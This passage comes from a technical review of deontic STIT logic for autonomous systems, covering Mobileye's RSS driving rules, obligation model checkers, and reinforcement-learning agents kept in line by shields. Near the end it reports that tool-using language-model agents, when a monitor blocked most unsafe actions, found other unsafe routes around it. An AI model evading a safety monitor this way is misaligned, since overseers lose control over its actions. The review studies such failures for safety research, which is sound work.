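The derivation does not give the car an absurd duty. If the other cars can still refuse to give way, i cannot ensure that they do, so under Horty's definition it has no duty to ensure it. It follows that i did not have the duty in step 3 either. The logic, rather than a fault in RSS, makes the rule lapse when the car starts to skid, just as the first version of rule 1 lapses when a crash becomes inevitable.

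The formula also misses what the rule means in RSS. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) illustrates the rule with a car that has a green light but must not drive into a vehicle blocking the junction. The rule limits what a car may do when it has priority. Under RSS, a car without priority does not need everyone's consent to merge, as long as the others can stop in time.

### Accidents between other cars

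The second consequence concerns accidents in which a car is not itself involved. By braking repeatedly, for instance, a driver may cause the car behind to brake, so that a third car runs into it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take RSS to hold that a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others, and they argue as follows:

1. Let φ be an accident between two other cars that i is able to facilitate. Then [i]ᵈφ means that i facilitates it.
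2. [i]ᵈ¬[i]ᵈφ means that i refrains from facilitating it.
3. RSS allows i to refrain from refraining: [i]ᵈ¬[i]ᵈ¬[i]ᵈφ.
4. This formula is equivalent to [i]ᵈφ.
5. RSS therefore allows i to facilitate the accident.

Step 4 is correct. A car refrains from facilitating an accident if it could facilitate it but doesn't, and when a car can refrain, its only alternative is to facilitate the accident. But step 3 therefore already contains the conclusion, and the logic adds nothing to the claim that RSS allows such conduct.

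That claim rests on two remarks in the RSS paper, both about computation. According to them, a car can work out its limits for each neighbouring car separately and then obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Computing limits pair by pair does not imply indifference to other people's accidents, and if all cars comply, no two of them collide.

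Step 1 is also doubtful. A driver who brakes repeatedly does not see to it that a crash happens behind them, because the other drivers can still keep their distance. The logic has no operator for making an accident more likely, so [i]ᵈφ does not describe the examples. A duty not to see to it that another agent cheats fails for the same reason.

RSS is still open to the objection that a car can brake repeatedly and comply, as long as it never brakes harder than the assumed limit, even if it can detect that the third car is following too closely. RSS holds only the third car responsible. Shashua had discussed chains of events in 2017, such as an aggressive merge that makes the car behind swerve into someone else. RSS can forbid that merge as a reckless cut-in, but it has no similar rule against the braking. Shashua also mentions "blame transitivity", under which whoever starts a chain of collisions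 is responsible for all of them, as a possible addition if society wanted to let a car escape one collision by causing another. Mobileye chose to leave it out. How far responsibility should extend along such a chain is a policy question that the derivation does not help to answer.

### A conflict between two of the rules

Formalising rules can reveal conflicts, and the formulas in the table do conflict, although Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do not point this out. Suppose car i wants to change lanes and can push in without the right of way.

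1. By rule 3, every undominated choice guarantees that i never proceeds without the right of way.
2. A car that never does so waits for the right of way (ignoring cars that move at the very moment they receive it).
3. Every undominated choice therefore guarantees that i waits.
4. Since i could push in, waiting is not settled, so each of these choices ensures it deliberatively.
5. Therefore i ought to see to it that it deliberatively waits, which contradicts rule 6.

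In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote rule 6 as a duty not to wait deliberatively, which conflicts with rule 3 in the same way. They claimed that both duties could hold in a model if every undominated choice contained a history on which the car proceeds without the right of way, provided the car would later avoid that history. This is false because one such history in an undominated choice cancels the duty under rule 3. The 2021 paper omits the claim and turns rule 6 into a permission, but the conflict remains.

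RSS avoids the conflict by using quantities that the formulas leave out. A car may move into a gap only if the car behind has room to brake. When g only stands for "has the right of way", the formulas can't distinguish assertive from aggressive driving. A designer who found this conflict would learn that the formulas need more detail, not that RSS is inconsistent.

### Duties at the next moment

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also ask which duties carry over from one moment to the next. A car may have a duty now to see to it that φ is true next, but have no duty at the next moment to see to it that φ is true. This can happen if the car makes a dominated choice now, because it may then reach a moment at which its best choices no longer ensure φ.

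They prove that the duty does carry over if the car makes an undominated choice. But the duty is then empty, because the choice guaranteed φ and every history through the next moment belongs to that choice, so φ is already settled by the time the duty applies. The same is true of their rule for duties to bring something about eventually, which assumes an undominated choice and that φ cannot be true yet.

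If someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, they ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas obtain this result only for models that satisfy an extra condition, roughly that tomorrow's best choices all include the visit. That comes close to assuming the result. The designer therefore has to choose values that produce the later duty, as in the overtaking example.

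Conditional duties help with some violations. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, uses the rule that a cottage must have no fence, but that any fence must be white. If having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and an unpainted fence 7, the owner ought to have no fence, and ought to make the fence white if there is one. But if it is already settled that there will be a fence, the rules contradict each other, which Shea-Blymyer counts as a weakness of the logic. A car that can no longer avoid a crash is in a similar position. Given the values, it may still be obliged to brake, but the formulas cannot express that it is violating a duty not to crash.

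### How the model checker works

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote the first model-checking algorithm for this logic. Its input is a formula and a weighted transition system, which is a finite graph of states whose arrows carry actions and numbers. An action may have several possible results. A further function combines the numbers along a run into one value. It may take the lowest number, a sum in which later numbers count for less, or the long-run average. If each number is the time left before a collision, for example, the lowest one measures the narrowest escape. To test whether the car ought to ensure φ, the program works as follows:

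1. For each action available now, it builds a copy of the system in which the car must begin with that action and is free afterwards.
2. It computes the best and worst values of any run of that copy.
3. It discards an action if another action's worst value is higher than this action's best value.
4. For each remaining action, it uses an ordinary CTL* model checker to test whether φ is true on every run. The car has the duty if all the remaining actions pass.

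The amount of computation grows with the number of actions and the size of the system, and exponentially with the length of φ. For a conditional duty, it also grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to tell whether the condition is met. If that takes ten steps, with three possible transitions at each, there are up to 59,049 sequences to examine.

Step 3 does not match the definition of dominance when other agents act at the same time. The program compares whole ranges of values instead of comparing choices state by state, so it would miss the warehouse robot's duty to signal before it turns. The proof of correctness does not account for this difference.

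The program never discards an undominated action, so every duty it finds is genuine. However, it may keep a dominated action and therefore miss a duty. Because the logic defines a permission as the absence of a contrary duty, every missed duty becomes a false permission, which is a worse mistake in a safety check than a false duty.

The ranges in step 2 also include the results of the car's own later blunders, so they often overlap.

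### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithm in Python and tested it on a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for joining and leaving a highway. If all cars use this controller, none collide. The first model represents one car. In this model, a collision can follow almost every state, because a car without the controller might drive recklessly. The second model adds another car's behaviour, so a collision occurs only if the first car does not yield and the other is aggressive. A third version changes the weights so that not yielding is among the best actions.

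| Duty or permission | One car | Second car added | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ought to ensure that it never collides | no, except after abandoning its entry | not at the start; trivially in states that cannot lead to a collision | not reported |
| ought to ensure no collision at the next step | no, except after abandoning its entry | yes, where it must decide whether to yield | no |
| may leave the highway early, e.g. as an ambulance | yes | not after a courteous merge | not reported |
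| may refrain from waiting for the right of way (rule 6) | yes, trivially | no | yes |
| may deliberatively ensure that it does not wait | no | no | yes |

In the first model, the car, like Jade, has no duty to avoid collisions because it cannot avoid them alone. Even on the condition that no collision ever happens, the car has no duty to ensure that there is none, because the definition excludes outcomes with collisions when ranking the car's actions but includes them when determining what those actions guarantee.

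The permissions need to be read with the same caution as Jade's. The checker classifies leaving early as permitted for the ambulance because it is compatible with one of the ambulance's best actions. By that definition, the car in the first model is also permitted to see to it that it collides, since it has no duty to ensure that it doesn't collide.

The last two columns show a trade-off. With one set of weights, the car has a duty to avoid a collision at the next step but no permission to drive assertively, and with the other it has the permission but not the duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas created the duty by giving a high weight to yielding. The checker is useful because it tests whether the weights produce the duties a designer intended, which few people could tell from the numbers. It does not test whether the car fulfils those duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also did not check a car that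 follows RSS, so the controller results are not evidence about those rules.

### Several cars, and the response from industry

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call avoiding collisions a group task, but they did not check a group's duty. Their algorithm accepts the combined system of several cars as input if the designer decides how to combine the weights. Comparing whole ranges is also appropriate for a duty of all the cars together, because nobody is outside the group. The obstacle is the size of the combined system, which has about a billion states for ten cars if each car's system has eight.

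Since then, nobody appears to have applied the method to several cars together. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) moved to a probabilistic logic and to learned agents. The case study therefore still covers only one set of rules. Supporters of the logic formalised these rules and tested them on one small controller, with other traffic as background.

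Neither Mobileye nor any standards body appears to have replied to the analysis. The engineering standards organisation IEEE (2021) reported that its working group on automated driving had reviewed RSS and other formal models. IEEE published the group's standard in April 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about other road users in a set of scenarios, such as how hard they may brake and how quickly they respond.

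Assumptions of this kind would change the results for the controller. The car could not guarantee safety because the model let other cars do anything, however reckless. A designer could remove the choices that the standard treats as unforeseeable, for each car separately. The remaining choices could still occur in any combination, so the independence of agents would hold. A car that kept its distance could then ensure that it did not hit the car ahead.

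## Experiments with the obligations of learned agents

An engineer wrote the highway controller in the driving case study, so at least one person knew how the car would behave. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies only rewards, and the agent learns by trial and error how to collect them. Somebody then has to compute what duties those rewards give the agent. Most of the measured evidence on this comes from experiments Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published in 2024.

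### From rewards to duties

A Markov decision process gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for entering each state. A policy specifies an action for each state. The best policy has the highest utility, which is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting less.

The designer builds a STIT model by unrolling the process into a tree. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, each action a choice cell, and each complete run a history whose value is the discounted sum of its rewards. For example, a robot that enters the same corridor three times passes through three different moments.

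Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call their logic Expected Act Utilitarianism. It gives each choice K a number Q(K):

Q(K) is the sum, over every moment m′ that may come next, of (the probability of m′ after K) × (the highest Q of any choice at m′).

If no further choices follow, Q(K) is the average value of the histories in K, weighted by their probabilities. An agent ought to see to it that φ when every choice with the highest Q guarantees φ. The statement φ may include probabilities. For example, P≥0.75(G¬p) means that the probability that p never happens is at least 0.75. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas showed that the choices with the highest Q correspond exactly to the best actions in the original decision process.

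This definition resolves Horty's gambling case, which the dominance ought left open. If p is the probability of winning, the agent ought to keep its stake of 5 when p is below one half, and ought to gamble it for 10 when p is above one half. Buying a one-in-a-million ticket for the same stake is forbidden unless the prize is worth more than 5 million, in which case it is obligatory. Because the obligation depends on the size of the prize, a designer has to give the outcomes numerical values, not just rank them.

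### A tree with two decisions

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the logic with a small tree. At the first moment the agent has two choices. The first choice leads to another moment with two more choices, and the second ends in one of two histories.

| Course of action | Possible values | Expected value | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| first choice, then the safe option | 7 | 7.0 | A |
| first choice, then the risky option | 8 (probability 0.7) or 4 (0.3) | 6.8 | B |
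| second choice | 10 (0.5) or 5 (0.5) | 7.5 | B |

The first choice is worth 7.0, since the agent can follow it with the safe option. The second is worth 7.5, so the agent ought to take it, and therefore ought to see to it that B. Under the dominance ought, the agent has no such duty, because the ranges of values overlap.

Now suppose the value of the history with the safe option rises from 7 to 10. The first choice is then the better one, with a value of 10. But the agent does not yet have a duty to ensure A by its present choice, because the first choice leaves the risky option open. The 2024 paper adds a version of Horty's strategic ought, under which an agent ought to ensure whatever every best policy ensures. The only best policy is now the first choice followed by the safe option, so the strategic duty changes from B to A.

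The non-strategic definition uses two different assumptions about the future. The value of the first choice is calculated as if the agent will choose well later, but the first choice guarantees an outcome only if that outcome follows whatever the agent chooses later. Professor Procrastinate would therefore have a present duty to accept the review but no present duty to write it. Under the strategic definition, the duty covers both steps, as the possibilist recommends.

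### Checking duties in a large system

An unrolled tree is usually infinite, but the checker never has to build one. It works on the decision process itself:

1. It finds a best policy by value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of how much each state is worth.
2. It deletes every action that this policy does not take. The remaining system has chance but no choices.
3. It passes this system to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, which tests whether φ is true from the starting state.

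Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the speed of this procedure on the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. They used a finite approximation compiled from recorded runs of a cart that moved at random. It had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and 5 possible results for each action, for a total of more than 3 million transitions.

They wrote 20 formulas about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart. For each formula, they checked whether the agent had a strategic duty to make it true and whether any policy could do so. The published table covers seven formulas. On a laptop processor from 2011, checking a duty took 21 to 25 seconds and checking an ability took 47 to 63 seconds. The paper's text gives 60 seconds as the upper limit for abilities, but one entry in the table is 63.38. Duties are probably faster to check because step 2 leaves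 fewer than 200,000 transitions, whereas checking an ability requires considering every policy.

These results show that the method can handle a system far larger than the highway controller, but they give little information about the agent's duties, because Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report only the times and not which duties the agent had. The checker also computes the best policy for the model instead of examining one that an agent has learned. It can therefore find that a badly trained agent has a duty that the agent regularly violates. To find out whether a particular agent complies, an engineer could keep the actions that agent takes in step 2 and run Storm on the result.

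### Keeping a drone away from a playground

The paper's second algorithm changes a policy that does not do what the designer requires. In the main test, a drone carries biohazardous material across a small grid to a hospital, and the shortest route passes over a children's playground. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, which rewards a quick arrival. In each state it can move in four directions, but strong wind sends 30% of its moves in a direction it did not choose.

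The designer requires the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. No policy can do so with a probability above 0.998, because of the wind, and the detour is almost twice as long. The policies in this test assign a probability to each action in each state, so an algorithm can adjust them gradually. It uses gradients, which give the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. One gradient raises the drone's utility and another raises its chance of avoiding the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare three methods:

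- Line search mixes the safest policy with the policy that has the highest utility, in 100 steps from one to the other, and takes the best mixture that meets the requirement.
- The average gradient method always moves in the average of the two directions.
- The alternating gradient method raises the chance of avoiding the playground whenever it is below 0.75, and otherwise raises the utility.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
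|---|---|---|
| highest utility, ignoring the playground | near 0 | 142 |
| line search | near 1 | about 110 |
| average gradient | near 1 | just below 110 |
| alternating gradient | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

(The figure for line search follows from the paper's statement that the alternating method does almost 10% better.)

Line search does badly because the mixtures in the middle are worse than either end. Utility falls for about the first 40 steps away from the safest policy and recovers only later, while the mixtures stop meeting the requirement after about 50 steps. The best acceptable policy is therefore the safest one, where the search began. The average gradient method makes the drone safer than the designer asked, which lowers utility, and it doesn't guarantee that the drone will reach the threshold. The alternating method loses about 15% of the highest utility and needs only one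 gradient per step, but its policy fluctuates around the threshold, so a designer has to stop at a step where the policy meets it.

A full gradient for this drone has 64 components, one for each action in each of 16 states. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried using only the largest components, at five step sizes. With 16 or more components, the drone reached about 0.75 every time. With only one, it almost never avoided the playground.

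They also tried a conditional requirement that if the drone flies over the playground, it must visit a checkpoint where somebody inspects its cargo. They treated this as a choice between avoiding the playground, with a utility just below 120, and visiting the checkpoint, with a utility below 40, and chose to avoid the playground. Visiting the checkpoint has such a low utility because the policy depends only on the drone's current position, which means the drone cannot switch to the short route once it has been to the checkpoint.

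The formula for this requirement is weaker than the rule in words. It requires the probability of visiting the checkpoint to be at least 0.9 only if the probability of flying over the playground is at least 0.75. A drone that crosses the playground on 70% of its flights and never visits the checkpoint therefore satisfies it. A designer who wants the drone to visit the checkpoint before every crossing should instead limit the probability that it reaches the playground first.

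### Learning without known rewards

The drone's designer knew all the rewards in advance, but learning agents often have to discover them and may do harm in the process. One precaution is a shield, a program that blocks any action that would violate a requirement. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a shield combined with the alternating gradient method in 24 random grid worlds of 12 by 12 cells. Each world had 10 walls, 10 pits that deducted 10 points and ended the run, 10 coins worth 5 points each, and a goal worth 10. To create a conflict with the rewards, they required the agent to avoid all the coins with probability above 0.75.

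Over 500 rounds of learning, the average probability of avoiding the coins, measured without the shield, rose and then levelled off. It approached 0.75 according to the text, but the graph's caption puts the plateau below 0.70. Either way, the average policy did not meet the requirement by itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a designer could remove the shield after this kind of training to save computation. Their results support doing so only for an individual policy that has passed a checker.

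Shielding alone was much worse at teaching the agent to follow the rule. When the agent followed only its estimate of the utility gradient, the shield kept it from breaking the rule during training, but without the shield, the learned policy would have avoided the coins with an average probability below 0.2.

### A duty after a slip

In the last test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave the checkpoint a high reward. The drone then had a duty to reach the checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. They forced the drone north, towards the playground, and ran the checker from there. It found a new duty to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. The drone could then try again from the start.

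They present this as a contrary-to-duty obligation. In this logic, a mistake lowers the rewards still available without making all later choices equally good, which is an advantage over models that give every history a fixed value of 0 or 1. But the example tests this advantage poorly, because the new duty arises after the wind blows the drone north, not after a mistake. The drone's original duty was to make reaching the checkpoint likely, and it fulfilled that duty if it followed the best policy, wherever the wind then blew it. A better test would start from a state that the drone can reach only by choosing a worse action.

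### Bad rewards give bad duties

In this logic, an agent's obligations are whatever its best policies ensure, and the rewards determine which policies are best. With the drone's original rewards, the best policy almost always flies over the playground, so the drone ought to see to it that it probably flies over the playground, which nobody would call an ethical obligation.

The repair method does not remove this duty, because it does not change the rewards. It looks for a policy that satisfies the statement inside the designer's requirement, "the drone avoids the playground with probability at least 0.75". The repaired drone does what the designer wants but violates its duty as the logic defines it. The checker derives the duty from the rewards, whereas in the repair method the designer imposes it.

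One reply is that the checker is useful because rewards can be bad. In their 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas maintained that the choice of a utility function implicitly embeds ethical and social values, which somebody needs to make explicit. A designer who ran the checker on the drone would learn, before the first flight, that the delivery rewards commit it to the playground route. That is a good reason to compute such duties, but not a reason to obey them.

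*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* separates two sources of a home care robot's duties. An explicit reward encourages the robot to finish its tasks quickly, while logical formulas express norms, such as serving breakfast after the shower on most days. In principle, the norms correspond to a second, hidden reward, and an agent that maximised it would obey them. But to write down that reward, a designer would first need a criterion for which histories deserve a high value, and the natural criterion is a logical statement of the norms. The paper acknowledges this circularity and notes that it goes against the basic premise of such logics, that duties come from utilities. A designer who already has the norms in writing can mark choices as allowed or forbidden without first constructing a reward.

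The paper's algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one by one. In each state it considers only the actions that keep the probability of satisfying the formula high enough, and switches to one of them if this raises the utility. The paper proves that the procedure stops at a local optimum, where no single permitted switch would raise the utility.

That proof has a gap, because the algorithm tests the probability from the state where it makes the switch, but the requirement concerns the probability from the starting state. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with probability at least 0.4. It has to pass through a junction, which it has an even chance of reaching. From there a slow route succeeds with probability 0.9 and a faster, more rewarding route with probability 0.5. The algorithm accepts the faster route, since 0.5 is more than 0.4, but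 the robot's overall chance falls from 0.45 to 0.25. Testing the formula again from the starting state after every switch would solve the problem.

The experiments used two systems, with four and six states. In the smaller one, the algorithm found the best permitted policy for both formulas tested. In the larger one, it got stuck in a local optimum both times. For a requirement to reach a certain cell, it stopped at a policy with a utility of 26, when the best permitted policy had a utility of 79. Random exploration helped, but for the other requirement, to reach a goal without entering a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. Such poor local optima in a six-state system suggest that the algorithm may do badly in larger ones.

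### One agent at a time

The drone's only opponent is the wind, and no other agent acts in the grid worlds or the cart-pole problem. The 2025 algorithm treats other agents as part of the environment's randomness. This is a serious limitation for duties that depend on expected values, because those values then depend on a prediction of what the other agents will do.

The cyclists Jade and Kai can both fulfil their obligations and still crash. Suppose a safe encounter is worth 1 and a crash 0. If Jade expects Kai to keep left with probability q, keeping left has expected value q for Jade and keeping right has expected value 1 − q. Jade therefore ought to keep left if q is above one half and right if it is below. If Jade has learned in traffic that keeps left and Kai in traffic that keeps right, each fulfils their obligation by keeping to the side they learned, and they crash. If both are still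 learning, each one's probabilities change as the other adapts, so an obligation that a checker has confirmed may later lapse.

The checker can also go wrong when several policies tie for best. An agent is defined as having a strategic duty only if all the best policies ensure the result, but the checker assumes there is only one best policy and picks one arbitrarily if there are several. It may therefore report a duty that does not exist. If q is exactly one half, for example, Jade and Kai have no duty to take either side, yet the checker would assign each of them a duty to take one side, and two companies that ran it separately could get opposite answers. The checker in the driving study made the opposite mistake and missed duties that did exist.

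Ties occur even in tiny systems. For one of the requirements, an exhaustive search of the six-state system found two best policies, which differ in a single state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that they could change the checker to require every best policy to pass. A simple way to do this would be to keep every best action in step 2 and have Storm test the worst case among the remaining policies.

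As with the cars in the driving study, a designer could check a whole team as one combined system, but its size is again an obstacle because five agents with 15 actions each have 759,375 joint actions in every state. The team would also need a shared reward, which agents from rival companies do not have.

### Later tests

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that checks obligations stated in a deontic logic for several learning agents together, or for agents built on language models. Several papers come close.

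Some work develops a theory for several agents but does not test it on learned agents. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) defines duties as the actions with the highest expected deontic value when several agents interact with incomplete information. It gives complete axioms and applies them to examples such as the Miners' Puzzle. In the usual version, ten miners are in one of two shafts that are about to flood, and a rescuer does not know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and if the rescuer blocks neither, one dies. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuer ought to block neither. Mu and Najib also cover several agents, but they compute responsibility rather than duties.

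Other model checkers deal with duties or with groups of agents, but not with what agents learn. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) checks the route of an unmanned aircraft taxiing to take-off past 3 to 40 obstacles, with queries taking between 41 and 116 milliseconds. The designer labels each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden by hand, so the program derives no duties. Ghosh and Smith leave scenarios with several aircraft to future work. *NORMC* (Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes) describes an older checker for compliance with norms, intended partly for teaching. *PSTV* (Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2026) presents a web tool that checks what agents with partial information can achieve in probabilistic systems, but not what their duties are.

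Researchers who train agents to follow norms have mostly used formalisms other than seeing-to-it logics. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use temporal logic to describe the conditions that violate each norm, and subtract points for every violation. They don't reward compliance because an agent might then prolong its run to collect more points. Their learner is a single Pac-Man in a maze with two ghosts, and it uses neural networks, whereas most earlier methods stored a value for every state and action in a table. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, made each norm a separate objective so that an agent could respect a ranking of norms. The 2026 paper reports that under a strict ranking, an agent may abandon its task and every lesser norm to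 slightly reduce the risk of violating the most important one.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, by Scheutz and Little, describes one agent that learns its duties from demonstrations in a simulated supermarket. The agent treats an action as obligatory in a state if every demonstrator took it there, and as permitted if they took different ones. Scheutz and Little concede that the demonstrators may just have taken the most efficient action. The agent can therefore classify the best action as obligatory even when it is not, much as the drone's logic does. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) has several agents learn norms, such as a rule that doctors must use three particular diagnostic tests. These norms are formulas of predicate logic, without operators for choice.

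Temporal logic is the usual approach for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents, and found that writing the specification is the hardest part. On one benchmark, between 25% and 34% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Engineers who wrote duties in a STIT logic would face the same difficulty. The method of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas would also need a list of states, probabilities and rewards, which a language-model agent does not come with. An engineer might compile the states and probabilities from logs, as for the cart-pole problem, but would still have to decide on the rewards.

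The review also reports a result resembling the failure of shielding alone. In one study of agents that use software tools, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give this kind of evidence little weight because most of the field's main claims rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.
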